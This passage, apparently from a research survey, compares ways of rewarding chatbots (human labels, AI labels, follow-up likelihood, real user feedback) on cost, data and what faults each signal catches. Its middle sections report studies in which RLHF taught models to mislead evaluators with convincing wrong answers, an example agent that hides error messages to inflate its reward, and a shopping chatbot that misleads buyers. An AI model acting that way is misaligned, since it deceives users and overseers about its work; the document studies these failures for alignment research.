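The average gains of 5.9 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger one were consistent over three training runs each but uneven across tasks. The two telecom sets account for almost all of the larger model's gain. The other seven sets improved by an average of only 0.4 points for the larger model and 2.7 for the smaller one.

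Telecom tasks differ because customers must do part of the work themselves. In one conversation, the agent asks the customer to check a phone setting, and the customer reports that it reads "2G only". Such a message shows whether the agent's last instruction worked. In an airline task, the agent changes the booking itself, and the customer may be unable to tell whether the agent did so correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this difference in what the customer can observe matters more than the length of the conversation.

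They also ran controls with the smaller model, one run per condition, to find out whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered.

| Use of the reactions | Average over nine sets | Average over two telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, λ = 0.5 | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Normal, λ = 0.1 | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Attached to the wrong step, one place off | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random signs | 32.7% | 26.3% |
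| Reversed signs | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Shifting the reactions by one step removed the benefit, even though the reactions were real. The shifted and random conditions make it unlikely that the benefit came from extra variation in credit alone. Reversing the signs more than halved the average score, so a system that consistently misread its users could do much worse than one that ignored them.

Real customers do not label their own reactions, so a developer would have to infer the labels from the customers' words. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested how much of the gain would remain if the labels were inferred.

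## What data each method needs and what it costs

RLHF needs people to compare answers before training can start. FLR needs 60 sentences and a capable chatbot model, and methods that learn from real follow-ups need a product that people already use. All of these methods also need computing power, but when people label the answers, computing is usually a small part of the cost of judging them.

### People, comparisons and prices

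A fairly small group of people can supply the labels for a large model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with 40 contractors. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that looks up its answers on the web. Its data came from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half. The tasks were difficult, so the researchers mostly hired people with university degrees and paid them by the hour. Each candidate first did a paid trial of a few hours. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves to check whether the contractors agreed with them.

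The number of comparisons varies more. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists public datasets of human judgements that range from 20,324 conversations (HelpSteer2) to 118,263 (Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness). Strong reward models are trained on several such datasets combined. PairRM was trained on about 490,000 annotations and ArmoRM on about a million, some of them by GPT-4.

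The most often quoted price for a human label, $0.67, comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The paper multiplied Google Cloud's 2023 list price for classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, by the 304 words in an average comparison of two summaries. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses the same figure, so it is not independent confirmation.

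Labels can be much cheaper when the task is simple. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people marked hate speech in 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, or about 8 cents each. At £9 an hour, the budget paid for 26 hours of work, or 19 seconds per comment. If comparing two chatbot answers took five minutes, each label would cost about $1.33 at the same wage and platform fee. At the same pace, a programmer who charged £60 an hour to check delete commands would cost about $9 per label.

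These estimates are close to Lambert's 2026 prices of about $1 or more for a human preference label, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. Published prices for expert labels are otherwise scarce, because developers usually buy them through contracts with specialised vendors. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate from the newsletter Interconnects that Meta spent around $8 million on preference data for Llama 2.

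### Labels from AI models

An LLM judge that picks the better answer is a cheaper alternative to both human labels and conversational-likelihood rewards. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.06 per AI label in 2023, and Lambert now puts the price below $0.01. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that in China, three annotators cost ¥6.3 for one pair of answers, while GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32.

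According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of AI labels. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the preferred answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, without judging individual pairs. They assumed that the larger model usually writes the better answer.

The savings come with lower accuracy. *HRLAIF* found that simple AI labelling was significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts, such as mathematics, than on open questions. A more careful, multi-stage procedure raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and increased the cost per prompt only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

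A developer can also pay people to check only part of the data. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and people then labelled a targeted 6% or 7% of them. Policies trained on the result did better than those trained entirely on human labels, for both chat and summaries. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the policies, and it might have favoured those trained on another language model's labels. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* starts with human labels for 15% of the data and has the reward model label the rest. It puts the average cost at about $0.10 per example and reports performance comparable to full human labelling.

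### Scoring 100,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts and wants to score eight answers to each. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

- A prompt and its answer together contain 500 tokens.
- A scripted reply contains eight tokens. The 60 replies in the appendix of *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* have about 350 words in total, plus punctuation. One complaint appears twice, so only 59 are different.
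- The reward model and the model that scores the replies are the same size, and the cost of a pass depends only on the number of tokens.
- One 500-token pass costs $0.000134. This is the figure in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* for scoring one example on rented A100 chips at $4.10 per chip per hour.
- The developer buys 100,000 comparisons to train the reward model, slightly fewer than Anthropic's dataset contains.

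A reward model reads each answer once, so it processes 100,000 × 8 × 500 = 400 million tokens. FLR reads each answer once as well, stores the intermediate results (this is called caching), and then scores the 60 replies from that point:

$$100{,}000\times 8\times(500+60\times 8)=784\text{ million tokens}$$

Without caching, the model would have to read the prompt and answer again for every reply, for a total of 24.4 billion tokens.

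| Method | Cost of labels or critiques | Cost of scoring 800,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, human labels at $0.67 | $67,000 | $107 |
| Reward model, human labels at $1 | $100,000 | $107 |
| Reward model, human labels at $10 | $1,000,000 | $107 |
| Reward model, AI labels at $0.01 | $1,000 | $107 |
| FLR | none | $210 |
| FLR without caching | none | $6,500 |
| FLR, fine-tuned on 100,000 critiques | about $575 | $210 |

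The $575 estimate assumes that GPT-4o, at 2024 prices, writes 200-token critiques and then rewrites them as user messages. The table leaves out the cost of writing the answers, training the reward model and fine-tuning the FLR scorer.

FLR is hundreds of times cheaper than a new set of human labels, but AI labels provide most of that saving. A developer who could pay $210 for FLR could probably also pay $1,100 for AI labels and a reward model, so cost alone is a weak reason to choose FLR. Labels are also a one-off expense, and scoring another 100,000 prompts would cost $107 with the reward model and $210 with FLR. At a saving of $103 per round, however, it would take about 650 rounds to recover even $67,000. A developer who downloads an existing reward model such as ArmoRM pays nothing for labels, and ArmoRM improved the trained policy about three times as much as plain FLR did.

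FLR could need even less compute. Zhang and colleagues also tested replies one at a time. Using only "What are you trying to say?", FLR picked the better answer 66.6% of the time, against 66.4% with all 60 replies. With a single reply, FLR would need practically the same compute as a reward model. However, they identified the best replies on the same benchmarks they used to measure accuracy, and the full list did better on ratings.

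Training the policy costs extra with any of these rewards. Shi and colleagues needed about 32 hours on one A100 chip to train models with roughly four to eight billion parameters, which would cost $131 at the price above. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 256 H100 chips for one to two days. Even at the price of the older A100, that would cost between $25,000 and $50,000.

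### How thinly feedback is spread in conversation logs

Real follow-ups are free, since users write them for their own reasons, but finding the useful ones takes work. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 read the 148,715 WildChat conversations that had more than one turn, looking for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. It found satisfaction in 1.3% of the users' messages and dissatisfaction in 4.4%. The resulting dataset has 20,281 examples, about 2% of WildChat's million conversations, or roughly 3% by the count of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Most WildChat conversations were excluded before GPT-4 read any, because they ended after one answer.

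Other researchers found much more feedback, partly because they looked for different things.

| Source | Conversations | How often feedback occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, sorted by GPT-4 | WildChat, more than one turn | 5.7% of user messages |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, sorted by hand | LMSYS-Chat-1M, more than one turn | 77 of 223 conversations |
| Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted by hand | 34 from WildChat | 30 of 34 second messages |

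Liu and colleagues counted as feedback any message implying that the answer fell short, such as a request to label an axis on a chart. They found feedback in 85 of 86 user messages from the fifth turn onward. The sample is small, and such a broad definition may include ordinary next steps. But when people checked 50 conversations, they found that GPT-4 had caught only 48% of the messages that expressed dissatisfaction, although 83% of its flags were correct.

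Cheaper models are less reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from 334,319 conversations. On the conversations they sorted by hand, only 43% of what Mixtral extracted was feedback, and it found 58% of the real cases. If the 43% holds for the whole dataset, about 75,000 of the extracted examples are real. GPT-4o-mini, using a prompt that Liu and colleagues improved, found only 36% of the feedback when it had to label every message in a conversation.

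Positive feedback is especially scarce. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 15 negative examples for every positive one. They point out that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, whereas thanking it has little practical benefit. They still collected 8,448 positive examples. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples beat the original in 78% of cases. A model trained on the same number of random conversations beat the original in 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on chatbot conversations of any kind.

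Users press reaction buttons even less often than they write feedback. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart. They trained their reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had a heart. If none of those 100,000 examples were repeated, collecting them would take around 100 million messages.

Sorting all 148,715 WildChat conversations with GPT-4o would cost about $1,700 at the prices above, or 8 cents for each example that Shi and colleagues kept. That cost per example is well below the price of a human comparison but above that of an AI label. The estimate assumes that an average conversation has 2,000 tokens and that GPT-4o writes 150 tokens of analysis for each user message.

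WildFeedback may be worth the extra cost. Shi and colleagues compared training on it with training on answer pairs that GPT-4 had judged without user feedback. They tested three models with two ways of producing the answers, and WildFeedback gave the higher AlpacaEval score in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. However, GPT-4 helped build both datasets. For WildFeedback, it summarised what the user wanted and then either wrote the preferred answer or filtered answers written by the model in training.

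### No users, or users of an older model

A new chatbot has no follow-ups to learn from, but its developer can still show its answers to contractors, score scripted replies or have a language model play the user. WildChat collected conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange, so the cost of the data was the computing bill. Meta could use heart reactions because its chatbot already had a very large audience, but it also trained the policy with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' comparisons.

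Logs also go out of date, because complaints about old answers become less useful as the model changes. Liu and colleagues found so few logs from newer models that they studied conversations with older ones and had a stronger model write new answers. For 1,000 LMSYS answers that had drawn complaints, a reward model scored the new answer higher than the original 86% of the time, although the stronger model wrote without access to the complaints.

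When the stronger model was given the complaint, its revised answer beat its own fresh answer in only 48% of comparisons, even when the reward model was also given the complaint. When the reward model wasn't given the complaint, the revised answer won only 19% of comparisons. The old feedback seems to have added little to what a better model could do without it, at least as scored by this reward model.

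Newer conversations may contain more feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found only 11 cases of feedback in 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot, less than half the rate in LMSYS, even though the chatbot made 48 errors in those conversations. They suggest people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally.

### Consent and privacy

Contractors know they are producing training data, but someone asking a chatbot for help with a database may not have this in mind, and the conversation can contain personal or company information. FLR avoids this problem when it scores answers, because it doesn't need replies that people actually wrote. RLHF can still raise it, since developers often take prompts from real users, as Han and colleagues did when they used production prompts to train for helpfulness.

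WildChat's contributors agreed to share their conversations. Its creators used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses in several languages. They replaced each user's IP address with a scrambled code after recording the country and state. Shi and colleagues note that researchers could still use these codes and the accompanying browser details to infer which conversations came from the same person. Software like this would probably also miss details such as the names of a company's internal database tables.

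Personalisation makes this harder, because a model that adapts to one user has to learn from that user's messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance when developers train on user interactions, but do not propose specific rules.

### Human labels inside the scoring model

Plain FLR requires no new preference labels, but the models it uses were trained partly with older ones. Zhang and colleagues list both of their scoring models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, as fine-tuned with DPO. Meta also trained a reward model for Llama 3 on annotators' comparisons, and Han and colleagues describe their own helpfulness data as very similar to that reward model's data. This dependence on earlier training is central to FLR, which relies on what chatbot models have already learned about how people react.

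The fine-tuned version depends on further judgements, because its critiques came from the UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 annotated. The paper is inconsistent about how many critiques the researchers used, giving 100,000 in the description of the experiments and approximately 10,000 in the discussion of the results.

In machine learning, "self-supervised" usually means that the training targets come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next token. FLR's scoring step is similar because nobody labels the answers. But people still decided which of the 60 replies indicate a good answer, and that decision determines whether a likely reply raises or lowers the reward. "Free of new preference labels" would describe plain FLR more accurately. The fine-tuned version is closer to learning from AI feedback.

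Reward models in RLHF also start from capable language models. Meta's model for predicting hearts, for example, began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods therefore rely on the existing labels, and the cost comparison above counts only what a developer has to add. This is reasonable for a developer who can download a finished chatbot model, but it would understate FLR's cost for one starting from nothing.

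There is some evidence that reply likelihood can work without preference training. Mehri and Eskenazi computed FED scores with a model trained on Reddit conversations, and the scores had a weak but clear correlation with people's ratings, although the test covered casual chat with a much older model. Researchers have also built user simulators from Gemma 3 models that had no instruction training. These simulators could supply reply probabilities for FLR, but the researchers did not use them that way.

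The hindsight log-ratio depends on earlier training even more directly, because the model has to treat the follow-up as guidance. All four models that Kleine Buening and colleagues tested had already learned to follow instructions. One of them, a version of Olmo3-7B, had been trained on example answers but not on preference pairs. It gained slightly on AlpacaEval, though less than the version that had also gone through DPO. The method can therefore work on a model that has had no preference training itself, though other chatbots may have written some of the example answers.

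A direct test would score the same answers with FLR's 60 replies twice, using Llama-3-8B before and after instruction training. Nobody appears to have published this comparison as of December 2026. Scoring all of the roughly 49,000 pairs in Zhang and colleagues' eight datasets with the model from before instruction training would cost about $26 under the assumptions above.

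## What each signal can and cannot detect about an answer

A fault in an answer can affect training only if it changes what a labeller chooses or what a user writes. Suppose the user who wanted to remove inactive accounts now asks for a script that does so every night. Answers C and D both contain scripts that delete the right accounts, but the script in D also copies each deleted account to a log file that it never clears. After six weeks the file fills the disk, and the database stops working. A labeller who tries both scripts sees them work. A user who receives D runs it, writes "Thanks, works perfectly" and closes the chat before the disk fills.

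If no labeller notices the log file and the answers seem equally good otherwise, C wins half the comparisons, and the best-fitting gap between their scores is zero, however many labels are collected. If 2% of labellers notice the problem and choose C, while the rest choose at random, C wins 51%. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 comparisons of this one pair. But the other 98% may slightly prefer D, perhaps because keeping a log looks thorough. If they choose D 55% of the time, C wins only 46% of all comparisons, and more labels make the reward model more likely to give D, the worse answer, the higher score.

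Replies have the same limit. If users write the same things after C and D, then

$$p(o\mid x,C)=p(o\mid x,D)\quad\text{for every reply } o$$

and the true likelihood of a reply can't distinguish the two answers. A language model that estimates these likelihoods might still give D a lower score, because it reads the script and may recognise the problem. In that case, the model is contributing its own judgement of the script. A model that predicted real users perfectly would expect thanks after D too, so a better predictor of users is not necessarily a better judge of answers.

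### Wrong answers that convince people

Labellers can also miss faults they could have found in the time they had, and training on their choices can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known correct answers. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

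In the reading task, the model argued for one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

The researchers tried two reward models for reading, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The last two columns below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

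| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the reading model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Some of the wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training (558 seconds against 540) but still made more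 mistakes.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result depends on how well the two-test rule represents real labellers. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Still, the researchers designed the rule to imitate superficial checking, so it's not surprising that the model learned to satisfy superficial checks. The reading results don't have this weakness, because both reward models learned from human judgements. Evaluators with more time might catch more errors in either task, but a developer who needs 100,000 comparisons can't spend hours on each, and script D would pass any test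 that took less than six weeks.

People may also hold their judgements less firmly than one would infer from a recorded label. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the time. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

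The swap suggests that people can find reasons for either answer when they have no strong view, but it came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing a random share of the labels before training reward models. Reversing 10% lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models by only 0.9 percentage points, although the gap between its scores for better and worse answers had begun to shrink. That gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A developer who checks only how often the reward model agrees with labels could therefore miss a serious loss of information. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs did much more damage than reversing them on the clearest ones.

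### Judging work that happens out of sight

A labeller can see everything a text-only chatbot produced, but may see only a report or a log from an agent that runs commands. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of what happened.

Let $s$ be the full course of events, $O(s)$ the part the evaluator sees, and $G(s)$ the true value of the outcome. The evaluator has to guess the rest, giving a probability $B(s'\mid O(s))$ to each course of events $s'$. If evaluators choose according to these guesses, standard RLHF learns the value

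$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

which is how good the outcome looks on average to someone with the evaluator's beliefs.

In one published example, an agent has to install software and can add an instruction that hides error messages. An empty log could mean that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −4, and not trying 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the log at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

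| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.4 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide its errors. More comparisons would make the estimate of 2.8 more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.0. With these numbers, RLHF would favor honesty only if the evaluator thinks there is at least a 75% chance that a failure was hidden when the log is empty.

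Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for when a policy earns more reward by making evaluators overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy makes its work worse to stop evaluators from underestimating it. For example, it might print a long log that nobody wants to read because the evaluator distrusts a run with no output. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur when RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, provided the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The result also covers DPO.

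A developer could try to correct for this by modelling what evaluators see and believe. This correction found the best policy in three of four small simulations, while standard RLHF found it in none. However, Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some information was missing. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator, a developer can learn only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that gives enormous value to succeeding with error messages switched off would fit the data just as well as the true one.

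Real developers also don't know exactly what their labellers believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a more general theory of such belief models and the ambiguity they leave. In practice, it is better to show evaluators the part of the work they couldn't see than to try to infer what they would have thought of it.

### Feedback after the consequences

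Evaluators could also wait to see what an answer leads to before judging it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead, so that nobody is harmed. Its main test uses a shopping chatbot that knows the features and prices of three products. The user has a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and has to ask the chatbot which products meet it.

In the ordinary version of the training, a language model playing the user judged the conversation immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other version, it found out whether the product met the requirement before judging the conversation. This information didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so the chatbot couldn't improve its reward by making a bad product sound good.

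The researchers then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained in each way, with 200 people. These participants also rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 twice, before and after buyers learned whether their product was suitable. True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
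|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

The training labels came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would label simulated outcomes. Shopping for one required feature is also an easy case, since the researchers knew in advance which consequence mattered. For script D, a simulation would need to cover six weeks and track disk space, and somebody would have to think of including disk space. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss causes and effects that play out over many stages.

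### What the user knows

Real users can test an answer in their own environment. Suppose answer A's command is correct in general, but the user's table has no column called `status`. Most labellers would approve the command because they can't see the table. The user gets an error message when they run it and will probably paste it into the chat.

| Fault | Labeller comparing two answers | Real user's next message | Language model predicting that message |
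|---|---|---|---|
| `WHERE` clause missing | Can see it, with some knowledge of databases | May report it after losing the accounts | May recognise it and expect a complaint |
| No `status` column in this database | Can't see it | Likely to report it at once | Can only guess |
| Log file fills the disk after six weeks | Can see it only by thinking ahead | Unlikely to mention it in the same conversation | May recognise it but still expect thanks |

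*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this information coding conversations contain, using almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents on public projects. Based on a language model's classification of the messages, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. The data also records which code the developers kept, which a training system can use even if they never comment on it. Only 59.4% of the agents' code survived into the saved versions of the projects.

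But users keeping code is weak evidence that the code is good. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code, developers kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing. An automated scan found that code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line as the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues note that people may have kept more because the agent had understood them better, or because they checked less. Either way, a reward based on what users keep would have favoured the sessions with more flaws per line. Like the growing log file, a security flaw usually has no noticeable effect on the day the user accepts the code.

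### Replies that nobody writes

Users can report only the faults they notice, and many don't report even those. Suppose users complain about 8% of a chatbot's answers. Perhaps 10% of the answers were bad and users complained about four in five of them, or perhaps 80% were bad and users complained about one in ten. The complaint rate is the same in both cases, so even ten million more conversations wouldn't show which is true.

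Modelling reactions separately from satisfaction helps only if the developer has other evidence about the silent users, such as a survey or a record of what they did next. Baumann and colleagues illustrate how much missing sessions could change the average rating. A language model rated the success of the sessions they collected at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If 10% of all sessions were missing because users had abandoned them, and these deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9. With 30% missing, it would be 51.2.

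Personal advice has the same problem, and its consequences may take longer to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to look for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The study found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. It treats this as a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

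Logs also don't include the user's reply to the answer they didn't receive. A user who complains about B might have complained about A too, perhaps because they wanted to deactivate the accounts instead of deleting them. Another user may have received A and said thanks, but that person had a different database and perhaps lower standards. A developer can randomly assign answers to users and compare the average reactions. This works well for a request that thousands of people make, but most requests are too specific to be repeated that often. For those requests, a labeller has the advantage of seeing both answers.

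A simulated user can also react to both answers, as many times as the developer likes. However, it has no database that might lack a `status` column. Unless the developer connects it to a program that runs the command, any error it reports is text generated by a language model, not the result of running the command. Likewise, the likelihoods of FLR's scripted replies may be good guesses about how a user would receive an answer, but they add no observation of what happened.

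### Changes of topic and changes of mind

Even when a user replies, the reply may have little to do with the quality of the answer. Baumann and colleagues classified the user as changing goals midway in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything and in 8.0% of other sessions. In such sessions, an instruction to undo the agent's work may mean only that the user wants something else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each piece of feedback is about the latest answer, although users sometimes return to an earlier one.

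Many valid complaints apply only to the user who made them. Before using complaints from real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model decide whether each one would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It accepted 47.9%. A human reviewer checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The complaint helps improve the answer for this user, but a model trained on it without any context could start giving everyone vegan pasta recipes.

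### Is user feedback too noisy to learn from?

Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter in practice. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations. Two of them checked each other's work on about half of the conversations, and their agreement on whether a message was positive feedback, negative feedback or neither had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People can evidently recognise feedback fairly reliably, but the researchers had more trouble using it to improve a model.

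They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote these answers either from scratch or after seeing the complaint. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more detailed requests from WildBench. The table shows the results with conversations from WildChat.

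| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints produced the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it did worse than ignoring them, by 4.6 points for Vicuna and almost 20 for Mistral. With conversations from LMSYS, using the complaints again did worse than ignoring them on WildBench, and it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate unstated wishes may become worse at following detailed instructions, which are common in WildBench. Most of the improvement over the untrained Mistral came from imitating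 a stronger model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that the evaluation is at fault. They asked two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, to revise answers with and without the user's feedback. Some of the faults in the answers came from real conversations, and the researchers planted the others, including missing details like the `WHERE` clause. One LLM judge was given the feedback and decided whether each revision had resolved the problem. Another compared the two revisions without the feedback and chose the better one.

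The informative cases are those where only the revision written with feedback resolved the problem, because a reliable judge should prefer that revision every time.

| Source of faults and reviser | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge right in telling cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |
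| Planted faults, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted faults, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% of 574 |

The same kind of judge preferred the original answers 98.7% of the time over versions that differed only in lacking a crucial detail. But revisions differ in many ways at once, and those written without feedback contained more changes of style, such as tone and formatting, which the judge apparently weighted too heavily. A policy in training also produces answers that differ in many ways, so a judge that can spot the missing `WHERE` clause in a carefully matched pair may overlook it in practice.

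The results from real conversations are much less certain than they appear in the table. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions about whether a problem had been resolved, they agreed with the judge at a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if most cases fall into the same category, but 0.24 is still weak support for the figures of 89% and 53%.

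If a user "corrects" a fact that was already right, the judge that sees the feedback can also count a revision that adopts the mistake as having resolved the complaint. The comparison judge would then be right to prefer the other revision, but the table would record an error. This may explain some of the apparent failures in the telling cases. The tests with planted faults avoid this problem because the researchers knew what was wrong. Feedback still clearly helped in those tests, and the comparison judge often missed the benefit, though less often than in the real conversations.

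Human labellers might not be able to judge the revisions either. In RLHF, labellers compare answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people do this with the revisions on a small scale and found it too difficult, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects.

A preference for polish over substance could easily explain why the reward model used by Liu and colleagues gave low scores to answers written with the complaint in view. It is a weaker explanation for the drop of almost 20 points on new WildBench requests. Failing to detect an improvement would keep a judge from raising the score, but wouldn't by itself lower it. Training on the revised answers may have given Mistral a plainer style or made it worse at following instructions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their results to carry over to training, but they only revised individual answers and trained no models.

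In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of answers with planted faults. It was right 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without help, but only 72.2% of the time on those it could fix only with feedback. Models seem to be worse at judging faults they can't correct on their own. This matters for rewards based on predicted replies because the policy scored its own answers in the plain version of FLR, so it may have missed many of the same faults both when writing an answer and when scoring it. Nobody appears to have tested reply likelihoods on these cases, although the planted faults would make that easy.

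Settling the dispute over training requires a test that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. A developer could train one model on revisions written with users' complaints and another on revisions written without them, then give both new programming tasks and run the code. That would show whether the first model had learned from the complaints to avoid faults that a computer can detect, although script D would still pass a short test run.

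## Whose preferences and which values each signal carries

Running a test can't show how frank a chatbot should be with an upset user. Suppose a user has read a partner's private messages, found complaints in them, and wants help writing a reply. Answer E says the user had every right to look and drafts an angry message. Answer F drafts a calmer one and adds that reading the messages was a breach of trust. The user would probably thank the chatbot for E. A labeller might choose either, depending on their own views and the labelling instructions. The partner, who will receive the message, takes no part in the labelling or the conversation.

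### How far annotators agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 on each pair of answers if every pair were equally contested. In practice, some pairs are nearly unanimous and others close to even. Agreement also depends on how developers choose their labellers. Labellers whose choices are checked against the researchers' own, as WebGPT's were, should agree with one another more than the general public would.

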